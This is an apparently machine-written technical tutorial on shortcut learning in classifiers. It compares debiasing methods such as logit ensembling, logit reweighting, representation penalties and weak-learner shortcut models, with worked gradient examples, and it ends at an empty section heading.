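# Keeping a classifier off shortcuts: adjusting logits during training compared with penalising representations

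## What a shortcut is and where training can discourage it

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, may learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds by whether there is water in the background. It then misclassifies a landbird photographed over a lake. Researchers also use the terms dataset bias, spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading its questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) unites these terms under one definition, in which a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Which features count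 as shortcuts therefore depends on the task. If the user wanted to classify habitats instead of birds, the plumage would be the shortcut, since the water would be relevant.

Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds live near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. An attacker can also deliberately add such correlations to the data.

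Two kinds of method discourage shortcuts during training. One trains a second model, the shortcut model, to predict the label from the cue, and uses its output to change the logits or the loss of the main model, which is the one people will use. The other penalises internal features that carry the cue, rather than adjusting the predictions.

### A digit classifier that reads colour

Biased MNIST is a small artificial example of the problem. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* by giving each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, its own background colour. (A 2021 dataset with the same name has seven cues instead of one.) The task is still to read the digit. A training image gets the colour of its class with a set probability, 99.7% in one version, and some other colour otherwise. In that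 version, about 997 of every thousand training images are aligned examples, in which the colour points to the true label, and the other three are conflicting examples, in which it points to a different label.

A neural network turns the pixels, layer by layer, into features, which are internal numbers that may respond to a stroke, a loop or a patch of red. The last layer combines the features into ten logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Plain training, also called empirical risk minimisation or "vanilla" training, adjusts the network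 step by step to lower the average cross-entropy over the training set.

Suppose the network ignores shape. It gives a logit of 8 to the class whose colour it detects and 0 to the other nine, so softmax assigns the colour's class a probability of about 0.997. The loss is 0.003 on an aligned image and 8.0 on a conflicting one, where the true class has a probability of about 0.0003. Averaged over the thousand images, the loss is 0.027. A network that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so using colour alone reduces the loss by almost 99%.

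Very little training signal is then left for learning shape. Training raises the true class's logit in proportion to the gap between that class's predicted probability and 1. Before any learning, the gap is 0.9 on every image, or 900 in total. Once the network uses colour, the gap is 0.003 on each of the 997 aligned images and nearly 1 on each of the three conflicting images, so the total falls to about 6.

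*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect. When one feature already classifies an example correctly, the example yields little gradient, the signal used to update the network, so the network doesn't learn other useful features. The paper demonstrates this with two classes of points on a plane. When a slight shift of the points made the classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not help.

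### Why colour comes first

Networks also learn colour earlier than digit shape. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits of which 99% were aligned, then tested them on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The networks identified the digit correctly 50% of the time, compared with 96% after training on data without the correlation. When the researchers made colour the label and the digit the cue, accuracy stayed at practically 100%. In their experiments, a correlation did harm only when the cue was easier to learn than the task. With colour as the cue, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rose and began to fall only after the network had fitted the aligned ones. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026)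 also found that networks learned colour before digit shape, using two classes of coloured digits.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network learns the shortcut before the real signal in one simplified setting. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps on random batches, learns the third input exponentially fast, and that input then suppresses the real signal. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to 0 on conflicting examples, where it doesn't. The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. For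 a constant share, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real signal too, without forgetting the third input.

Ease of learning does not fully explain why classifiers use shortcuts. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divided the digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and gave a linear classifier one extra input representing background colour. A linear boundary on the digit features could separate the classes perfectly, and the colour was not fully reliable, but the classifier still used the colour. The stronger the correlation between colour and class in training, the worse the classifier did when the test data reversed it. The paper traces this to two imbalances that the colour cue creates in the data: a geometric one, which affects even a classifier trained indefinitely, and a statistical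 one, which affects training that stops after a finite time. A remedy that looks for shortcuts among the features a network learns first may therefore miss some.

### What a test can reveal

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data with the same shortcut as the training set, such as when researchers split one collection at random. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on test data where researchers have removed, randomised or reversed the shortcut. A network that reads only colour scores about 99.7% in-distribution on the digits above, and a network that reads only shape can score the same, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by in-distribution accuracy. In Bahng and colleagues' runs, plain training scored 100% in-distribution at every strength of the colour cue, while its shifted accuracy ranged from 10.4%, about chance, to 89.1%.

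Results on many benchmarks seem to conflict with this, because models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on data from elsewhere, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to the benchmarks, most of which do not shift spurious correlations in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found coherent subsets, some making up more than half of the test set, in which higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to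 produce a negative relationship. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out that in such cases, anyone who chooses models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the ones that perform best on shifted data.

To reveal a shortcut, the test data must also change how the cue is paired with the label. Suppose the training pictures show frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, and the test pictures show frogs in the sky and birds in swamps. Both backgrounds are familiar, but their pairing with the label has changed. This is a shifted cue, which Bahng and colleagues call a problem of "cross-bias generalisation". If the training pictures instead show both animals in the wild and the test pictures show both indoors, the pictures come from a new domain, but the cue has not shifted because the background never distinguished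 frogs from birds.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure the two kinds of change separately. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both training and test data but relate differently to the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two. Coloured digits show almost only correlation shift, while PACS, a set of images in several visual styles, shows mostly diversity shift. Most algorithms they tested beat plain training on at most one of these kinds of data. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) offers as a reason that a model may do worse in a new domain because a familiar style is missing, even if it never used that style to choose the class. A good result on new domains is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents shortcuts.

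### Weights, logits and features

To discourage the network from using colour, training can change the weight of each example in the average loss, the logits that go into the loss, or the features from which the network computes those logits.

Example weighting multiplies each image's loss by a number that is larger for conflicting examples. The three misleading images in a thousand can then count for as much as the other 997. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used a version of this as a baseline in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, giving an example less weight the more probability a shortcut model assigned to its correct label. The method needs at least a few examples that go against the cue, because weighting cannot add missing ones. The baseline also did poorly when the cue only ruled out one of three answers. The shortcut model then gave the correct label a probability of about one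 half on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

When training adjusts the logits, the shortcut model contributes to the prediction used to compute the loss. Suppose 3s are usually red. On a red 3, the shortcut model already predicts the right digit, so the loss is small and the main model gains almost nothing by learning that red means 3. On a red 7, the shortcut model favours the wrong digit, so the loss is high and the main model can reduce it by learning the shape of a 7. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, so a model can give their colour without using the picture. A branch that receives only the question lowers the loss when the banana is yellow and raises it when the banana is green.

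A representation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the features encode the cue, or depend on it, more strongly. Bahng and colleagues penalise statistical dependence between the main model's features and those of a network that can use only the cue. For coloured digits, that network processes one pixel at a time. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, instead pull together the average features of images that share a label but differ in the cue. They act on features because, they argue, the backbone, which computes the features, can still encode the cue even when example weighting has made the final predictions more robust. The same argument applies to adjusting logits, which also affects the features only through the loss on predictions.

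Clark and colleagues object to methods that remove information about a cue from the features, because some cues are also part of the task. For example, a model can guess an answer from the wording of a question, but it also needs that wording to answer properly. This objection has little force for the background of a digit, which a classifier can ignore without doing worse at the task. Bahng and colleagues partly address the objection by adding their penalty to the ordinary loss, with the aim that the main model should keep useful signals that the shortcut model also captures.

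### What the user has to know

The most demanding methods need cue labels, which record the cue's value, such as the background colour, for every training example. Deng and colleagues' penalty requires them, as does GroupDRO, a widely used method that concentrates training on whichever combination of class label and cue value currently has the highest loss. Cue labels are expensive, and for some cues they are hardly possible, because nobody can list every texture by which a network might recognise an animal.

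A model of the cue is often easier to obtain. The user must know what kind of shortcut to expect and be able to build a predictor that uses only that shortcut, such as a model that answers questions about a picture from the question alone. The logit methods of Clark and colleagues and of Cadene and colleagues require this knowledge, as does the penalty of Bahng and colleagues.

Other methods need neither. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first network's loss exaggerates whatever is easy to learn, and the second network gives more weight to the examples on which the first fails. This approach assumes only that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar supports that assumption in one setting, but the linear classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues show that it does not always hold. Some cue labels may also still be needed. In its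 review of earlier work, *NeuronTune* (2025) describes a middle group of methods that do without extensive labelling of the training data but need a small labelled held-out set to perform at their best.

### Where the names come from, and why the shortcut model goes

Bahng and colleagues tested their independence penalty, ReBias, against two methods they called "logit ensembling" (from Clark and colleagues) and "logit re-weighting" (from Cadene and colleagues). In the original papers, Clark and colleagues describe training an ensemble, and Cadene and colleagues describe a mask over the model's predictions. The variant of Clark and colleagues' method in the comparison is called Learned-Mixin+H. "Re-weighting" is an awkward name for the mask, which scales the scores of individual answers within an example, because Clark and colleagues had already used "reweight" for their baseline, which changes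 how much a whole example counts.

All three methods start from a model that can use only the cue. Logit ensembling combines this model's predictions with the main model's, logit reweighting uses its output to scale the main model's logits, and ReBias penalises dependence between the two models' features. Bahng and colleagues could therefore compare the training objectives in isolation.

None of the three methods keeps the shortcut model after training. Removing it changes nothing in ReBias, where it never enters the prediction, but is essential in the logit methods. On the red 7, a colour model of the kind described above favours 3 over 7 by about 8 logits, so if an ensemble kept it, the main model would have to favour 7 by 8 logits just to tie. This handicap is useful during training because it makes the main model learn from evidence other than colour, but afterwards it would put the shortcut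 back into the prediction. Clark and colleagues therefore test the main model alone, and Cadene and colleagues delete the question-only branch. The main model can then score lower in-distribution than a plainly trained one, because colour does predict the digit there. Such a drop does not by itself mean that the method has failed.

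## Building a model that captures the shortcut

Logit ensembling, logit reweighting and the independence penalty all need a shortcut model that has learned the cue and little else. Bahng and colleagues express this as two conditions on the class of models the shortcut model comes from, such as all networks that process one pixel at a time. The recall condition is that, for any joint distribution of cue and input, some model in the class can predict the cue. The precision condition is that, given the cue, the output of every model in the class is independent of the real signal. For coloured digits, one-pixel networks meet both conditions if they can tell all ten colours apart and their output on red images does not depend on whether the digit is a 3 or a 7.

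When recall fails, the main model still relies on part of the shortcut. Suppose each digit class also had its own border pattern, and the shortcut model used only the background colour. The main model could then lower its loss on wrongly coloured images by using the border instead of the shape.

When precision fails, the shortcut model has learned some of the task. The loss is already low on many images where shape gives the answer, so the main model gains little by learning shape. In bad cases, the main model learns to contradict the right answer. Bahng and colleagues expect neither condition to hold perfectly, so the practical question is how far a given shortcut model falls short of each.

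### Cues that the user can name

The most direct method is to write down features that describe the cue and train a simple classifier on them. Clark and colleagues did this for natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 labelled pairs, sentences that share many words usually have the label "entailment". The test set HANS includes pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", which share every word although neither entails the other.

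Clark and colleagues built their shortcut model for this cue as a linear classifier with five features. Three record word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and two measure how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. They forced the classifier to give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so it could only separate entailment from the rest. They also gave entailment and non-entailment equal total weight, which kept the classifier from learning how common each label was.

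The benefit depends on how closely the shortcut model's features match the cue. For questions about a passage, Clark and colleagues built a shortcut model that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question. They tested the main model on passages with an added distractor sentence that resembles the question. With the simplest form of logit ensembling, the main model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 42.5 to 44.4. It rose to 47.2 when the shortcut model ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat those from the question. That refinement relied on knowledge of how the test set was made, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have.

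A shortcut model can also receive only part of the input. Cadene and colleagues use a branch that receives only the question, and Clark and colleagues use a model that receives only which of 65 openings the question has, such as "What color is". It is easy to argue that such models are precise, because a model without the picture cannot learn to recognise what is in it.

Bahng and colleagues instead restrict the shortcut model's architecture, which suits cues that nobody can list, such as textures. For images, they use a convolutional network with a small receptive field, which is the area of the image that can affect one feature. For video, they remove the model's access to motion.

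| Task | Main model | Shortcut model | What one feature of the shortcut model can use | Its in-distribution accuracy | Its shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 7×7 windows | 1×1 windows | one pixel | 100% | 10% |
| Photographs, 9 classes | ResNet18 | BagNet18 | a patch 43 pixels wide | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| Action videos, 10 classes | 3D-ResNet18 | 2D-ResNet18 | one frame | 50.7% | 18.4% |

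The digit model is close to ideal, because its accuracy falls to chance once colour and digit are unrelated. The evidence for BagNet18 is much weaker. Its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on a measure that gives more weight to unusual combinations of texture and class, while the plainly trained ResNet18, whose receptive field is ten times as wide, lost 2.0 points. Either small patches contain a good deal of real information about the object, or the measure does not isolate the textures that BagNet18 uses. In the video test, mime artists perform the actions without props or scenery. The single-frame network still scored above the 10% expected by chance and almost matched the plainly trained 3D network's 18.9%.

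### Letting a weak network find the cue

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model, TinyBERT, on the same MNLI data as their main model, BERT-base, without describing the cue. TinyBERT has two layers and 4 million parameters, while BERT-base has 110 million parameters. They expected the small model, which they call a weak learner, to pick up surface patterns because it could not learn much else.

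TinyBERT reached 67% on ordinary MNLI test pairs, against 84% for BERT-base. On HANS it was right on 99.8% of the pairs where word overlap gives the correct answer and 0.4% of those where it does not, so it almost always followed the overlap cue. Sanh and colleagues then categorised 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had misclassified with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in about 460, of which about 430 had a negation such as "not" in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment in about 510, and in about 430 of these the sentences shared at least five words. Earlier researchers had found both cues by hand. The count is good evidence that a weak learner can find known shortcuts unaided, but it does not measure what share of unknown shortcuts it would find. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction,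 and left this for later work.

They then tried larger weak learners. Up to a point, the main model did better on the HANS pairs that conflict with the overlap cue, while its accuracy on MNLI fell. With a weak learner of 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on those HANS pairs, but only 3% on the pairs where overlap does indicate entailment and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance for three classes. It was therefore answering "not entailment" on about 97% of HANS pairs, whichever answer was correct. A test set containing only conflicting examples would have hidden the damage from this failure of precision.

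A large network can also be weak if it is trained on little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a full-size BERT-base on 2,000 random MNLI pairs, about half a percent of the set, and used it as the shortcut model. In the comparison by Sanh and colleagues, a main model trained using this approach scored 80.7% on MNLI and 55.2% on the conflicting half of HANS. With TinyBERT as the shortcut model, the scores were 81.4% and 56.4%, so the choice between the two made little difference.

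Stopping training early is another option, but the right moment is hard to find. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that a plainly trained network typically memorises the conflicting examples too after just a few passes through the data. Its features then no longer separate the conflicting examples from the aligned ones.

### A loss that favours easy examples

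Generalised cross-entropy reduces this problem by changing the shortcut model's loss. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed it for data in which some labels are wrong. If p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

The loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. As q approaches 0, it becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1), compared with −1/p for cross-entropy, so each example's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Examples with high p therefore keep nearly their full gradient, while those with low p lose most of theirs.

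A network that classifies by colour treats a red 7 like a mislabelled 3. In the earlier example, it gave the true class a probability of 0.997 on aligned images and 0.0003 on conflicting ones. With q = 0.7, the factor p^q is 0.998 for an aligned image and about 0.004 for a conflicting one. Under cross-entropy, the three conflicting images in a thousand supply about half of the remaining training signal and push the network towards shape, but under the generalised loss they supply only about 0.4%. At the start of training, when p is 0.1 for every image, the factor is 0.2 for all of them, so the loss amplifies a preference for the cue only once the network has begun to form one.

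Nam and colleagues measured what the generalised loss contributes. On digits with 99% aligned examples, a plainly trained network got about half of the conflicting images right, so it had partly learned the task. A network trained with the generalised loss was close to random guessing on them. The researchers then used each kind of network to decide which examples the main model should concentrate on. The main model's shifted accuracy was 49.9% with the plainly trained network, no better than with plain training, and 74.0% with the other. On photographs where the cue was the type of image corruption, the figures were 25.2% and 41.4%.

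Generalised cross-entropy also works on medical images. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) used X-rays in which image source was correlated with pneumonia. A network trained with this loss quickly fitted the aligned images and kept a much higher loss on the conflicting ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) trained several shortcut models for only a few iterations and still found generalised cross-entropy better than ordinary cross-entropy, which suggests that early stopping does not replace it.

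A large q makes training difficult. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with mean absolute error, which equals the case q = 1 up to a constant factor. Its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs. The formula also has no term for cues, so if the task is easier than the shortcut, the network learns the task and precision fails.

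### One shortcut model per class

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* that training on several classes at once produces a poor shortcut model. They compared a network that chooses among all the classes with a set of yes-or-no networks, one for each class. The multi-class network became confident more slowly on aligned examples and sooner on conflicting ones, the opposite of what a shortcut model should do. They attribute this partly to softmax, whose probabilities must sum to one, so lower confidence in one class means higher confidence in the others.

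They therefore train one binary classifier per class, called a bias expert. A previously trained TinyBERT model gives a confidence c for each example. For the entailment expert, they weight entailment pairs by c^α, which favours easy pairs as generalised cross-entropy does, and all other pairs by (1 − c)^α, which favours hard ones. Without this second weighting, the neutral expert could learn that a pair with neither word overlap nor negation must be neutral, and so be confident about neutral pairs that contain no shortcut for their own class.

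Logit ensembling with the experts raised the main model's accuracy on HANS to 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for Sanh and colleagues' method, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 83.3% to 82.7%. Removing the weighting reduced the HANS figure to 70.0%, and replacing the binary classifiers with three multi-class ones reduced it to 68.5%. With 10,000 training steps instead of three full epochs, the experts gave 71.0% on HANS and 83.3% on MNLI, which matched the older method on MNLI and beat it by about three points on HANS. The gain on HANS therefore doesn't come only from giving up accuracy on MNLI. The approach needs an extra network for every class, which is acceptable for three labels but not for a thousand.

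### When the deeper network takes the shortcut

Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, use a deep network to capture the cue and a shallow one to capture the task, which seems to contradict the use of TinyBERT. Their argument is based on rank, roughly the number of independent directions that an attribute needs in a network's internal features. Colour needs few directions, while digit shape needs many. They derive a bound, proportional to r^(−d), on the probability that an attribute of rank r survives to depth d. The bound for an attribute of rank 2 is 8 times the bound for one of rank 4 at depth three and 32 times at depth five, so depth increasingly favours the simpler attribute. The theorem assumes that both attributes predict the label equally well. They found the predicted pattern in untrained networks with three to five layers, where a linear classifier recovered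 both colour and digit less well as depth increased, with a greater loss for the digit.

DeNetDM first trains a deep and a shallow branch together, adding their features before a shared final layer. For the digits, the deep branch has three hidden layers and the shallow branch has one. The deep branch comes to rely on colour, which leaves the digit to the shallow branch. The method then freezes both branches and trains a third network, which becomes the main model, in combination with the deep branch while also teaching it to imitate the shallow one. On digits with 99% aligned examples, it reached 85.2%, compared with 61.9% for Nam and colleagues' method and 82.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The researchers tuned the branches on a small validation set with cue labels, so the method still needs some cue labels even though its training procedure suggests otherwise.

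The two results are compatible because the networks are trained under different conditions. TinyBERT trains alone on a task that is too hard for it, so it learns surface patterns instead. DeNetDM's branches train jointly on tasks that the shallow one can partly solve, and the difference in depth influences which branch learns which attribute. Being small or shallow does not by itself make a network a good shortcut model.

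### Asking a language model for candidates

Weak learners and special losses produce a network without an explicit list of the cues it uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) returns to explicit features but uses a language model to propose them. The model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any input. A program then runs the code on labelled data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the sample.

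A classifier may not use every pattern in its data. To test whether it uses a particular one, the method has GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses. The method found ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap and negation. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

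Ravuru and Srivastava trained a shallow shortcut model on the confirmed true-or-false features. Logit ensembling with additional example weighting then raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. With ordinary training, their BERT scored about 52%, ten points below the one in Jeon and colleagues' comparison, so the final scores of the two methods cannot be compared directly.

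As a control, they applied the method to film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" are part of the task. Thirteen word patterns predicted the label and occurred often enough to test, and the rewriting test confirmed none of them as shortcuts. This is the right outcome, since a shortcut model built on such words would violate the precision condition.

Better knowledge of the cue did not always produce a better main model. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK's patterns recovered six of eight identity groups whose mention is correlated with the label, while a ranking of single words found only insults. Yet with logit ensembling, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and group where the model does worst) was 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns and 69.3% with the single words. The main model trained with UNMASK's patterns made fewer errors on harmless comments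 that mention a group but more on toxic ones. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that cannot be written as a line of code, such as topic or style.

### Training it first or alongside the main model

Clark and colleagues, Sanh and colleagues, and Jeon and colleagues all train the shortcut model first and then freeze it. The user can inspect the frozen model before relying on it, and the frozen model cannot learn the task while the main model trains.

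*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains the main model and the shortcut model at once. The two may share an encoder, the part that turns a sentence into features, so the method stops the shortcut model's loss from updating any shared parameters. Otherwise that loss would train the cue into the main model. Joint training has a clearer purpose in Bahng and colleagues' method, where it means the penalty can follow the main model if that model moves from one form of the cue to another. Training alternates between the two networks. The shortcut model's updates keep it accurate on the labels while making its features as dependent as possible on the main model's.

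No experiment described here isolates the effect of freezing. In the results Sanh and colleagues collected, the main model scored 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MNLI with Clark and colleagues' frozen word-overlap model, and 64.6% and 84.2% with the end-to-end method, but the two methods differ in more than whether the shortcut model is frozen. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) treats them as variants of one procedure and warns that neither ensures more robust features inside the main model, so those features need to be probed separately.

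### Checks before use

The first check is to measure the shortcut model's accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting examples. A good result looks like TinyBERT's on HANS, with 99.8% on the aligned half and 0.4% on the conflicting half. This check requires a small set of examples with cue labels or a purpose-built test set. If neither exists, the user can get a rough warning by comparing the shortcut model's in-distribution accuracy with that of the plainly trained main model. If the shortcut model is nearly as accurate, it has probably learned much of the task.

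The training examples that the shortcut model gets wrong with high confidence are also worth reading, because they show which cue it has learned. The main model needs these examples to learn anything beyond that cue. Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contained enough of them. When they added an artificial prefix that correctly indicated nearly every label, few such errors remained, and the main model's accuracy dropped even with debiasing.

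These checks should include data that the shortcut model has not seen. Clark and colleagues point out that both models normally train on the same examples, so an overfitted shortcut model can be right about a conflicting example because it has memorised it. A linear classifier with five features rarely has this problem, but a large network needs the test. Logit ensembling uses the shortcut model's probabilities as well as its top choice, so the user should also check that the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct.

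## Adding the shortcut model's log-probabilities to the main model's

Logit ensembling trains the main model as one half of a pair. For each training example, the frozen shortcut model gives every class a probability b, and the main model gives every class a probability p. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Adding the log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the main model's probability p by the shortcut model's probability b for each class, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, which gives p̂. Training minimises the cross-entropy of p̂ but updates only the main model. After training, the main model is used alone, and its predictions come from p.

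Researchers call this a product of experts, meaning a model that multiplies the predictions of several others. Clark and colleagues call their version the bias product. He, Zha and Wang (2019) proposed the same method at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They describe it as fitting a residual because the main model learns what the shortcut model leaves unexplained. They add raw logits rather than log-probabilities, which gives the same result because the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every class.

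The name "product of experts" sometimes refers to other methods. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses it for example weighting that divides each example's loss by the shortcut model's highest class probability raised to the power 1.5, whether or not that class is correct. A red 7 that a colour model confidently classifies as a 3 therefore gets the same low weight as a red 3, although the red 7 is the example that could teach the main model about shape. A real product of experts treats the two images very differently, so Mathew's results are not evidence about logit ensembling.

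### The assumption behind the product

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a short derivation. Let x_b be the cue, x_r the rest of the input and c a class. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) × p(x_b | c, x_r).

Now assume that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. The last factor then becomes p(x_b | c), and a second use of Bayes' rule makes this proportional to p(c | x_b) / p(c). The result is

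p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) × p(c | x_b) / p(c).

Cross-entropy trains the combined prediction to match the left-hand side. The shortcut model supplies p(c | x_b), so the main model must supply p(c | x_r), the prediction from everything except the cue. Training a model for p(c | x_r) directly is usually impossible, because removing the word overlap from a pair of sentences would change their meaning.

Coloured digits satisfy the assumption because their colour depends only on the label. Among images of a 3, for example, colour is independent of the handwriting.

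The formula divides by p(c), the overall frequency of the class, because the other two factors each include it already. Suppose 80% of examples belong to one of two classes, and neither the cue nor the rest of the input adds any information. Both models then predict 80% for that class. Multiplying their predictions gives 0.64 for that class and 0.04 for the other, which normalises to 94% for the first. Dividing each product by its class's frequency brings this back to 80%.

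Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(c). In MNLI the classes are equally common, so dividing would change nothing. For questions about passages, their shortcut models cannot easily represent class frequencies. In visual question answering, they do not want the main model to use those frequencies. When classes are unequal, leaving out the division makes the main model learn p(c | x_r) / p(c), so it predicts as if all classes were equally common. This lowers accuracy if the test data has the same class frequencies as the training data.

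A later method from the same group, described in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020), trains a small and a large network together and restores the term by adding the log of the class frequency to each prediction. To enforce the independence assumption, the method also fits a separate small classifier to each network's features at every step and combines the two classifiers using the formula above. If both networks' features contain the same information about the label, the formula counts it twice and the loss rises, so training tends to remove it from one network's features.

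They tested this on digits with a small coloured patch that matched the label 90% of the time. Accuracy on shifted data was 58.5% with plain training, 69.4% with the two networks trained jointly and 74.3% with the independence step added. But on photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, the independence step lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.0%. They also tried training the small network first and then freezing it, as in their earlier work. This always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance, probably because the small network had learned much of the task as well as the cue.

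### What each example teaches the main model

Let m_j be the main model's logit for class j and y the true class. Up to a constant, the loss is

−m_y − log b_y + log Σ_k b_k exp(m_k).

The derivative of the last term with respect to m_j is p̂_j. The first term contributes −1 for the true class, and the second contributes nothing because the shortcut model is frozen. The gradient is therefore p̂_j − 1 for the true class and p̂_j for every other class. Plain training has the same formula with p in place of p̂.

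Suppose there are three classes and the main model has learned nothing yet, so p is 1/3 for each class. The cue points to class 1, and the shortcut model outputs b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Since p is uniform, p̂ equals b. A negative gradient in the table means training raises the logit.

| Training and true label | Class 1 (the cue's class) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling, label 1 (aligned) | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
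| Ensembling, label 2 (conflicting) | +0.90 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Plain training, label 1 | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Plain training, label 2 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |

Plain training pushes the true class up by 0.67 on both examples. Ensembling pushes it up by 0.10 on the example where the cue is right and by 0.95 on the one where it is wrong.

Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time, as the shortcut model predicts. Under ensembling, the average gradient on class 1's logit is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, so training doesn't push the main model to connect the cue with class 1. Under plain training, the average is −0.57, and the main model quickly learns the connection.

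Ensembling also differs from example weighting in the direction of the update. On the conflicting example, ensembling lowers class 1 by 0.90 and class 3 by 0.05. Example weighting can enlarge the plain update, but for this example it lowers the two wrong classes equally whatever the weight.

He et al. describe two extreme cases. If the shortcut model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the shortcut model gives every class the same probability, the method is equivalent to plain training. Sanh et al. add the case where the shortcut model is certain and wrong, in which the main model keeps receiving a gradient even after it classifies the example correctly. With two classes, a main-model logit of 5 in favour of the right answer leaves a gradient of only 0.007 under plain training. If the shortcut model has a logit of 5 in favour of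 the wrong answer, the two logits cancel and the gradient is 0.5.

### When the shortcut model is overconfident

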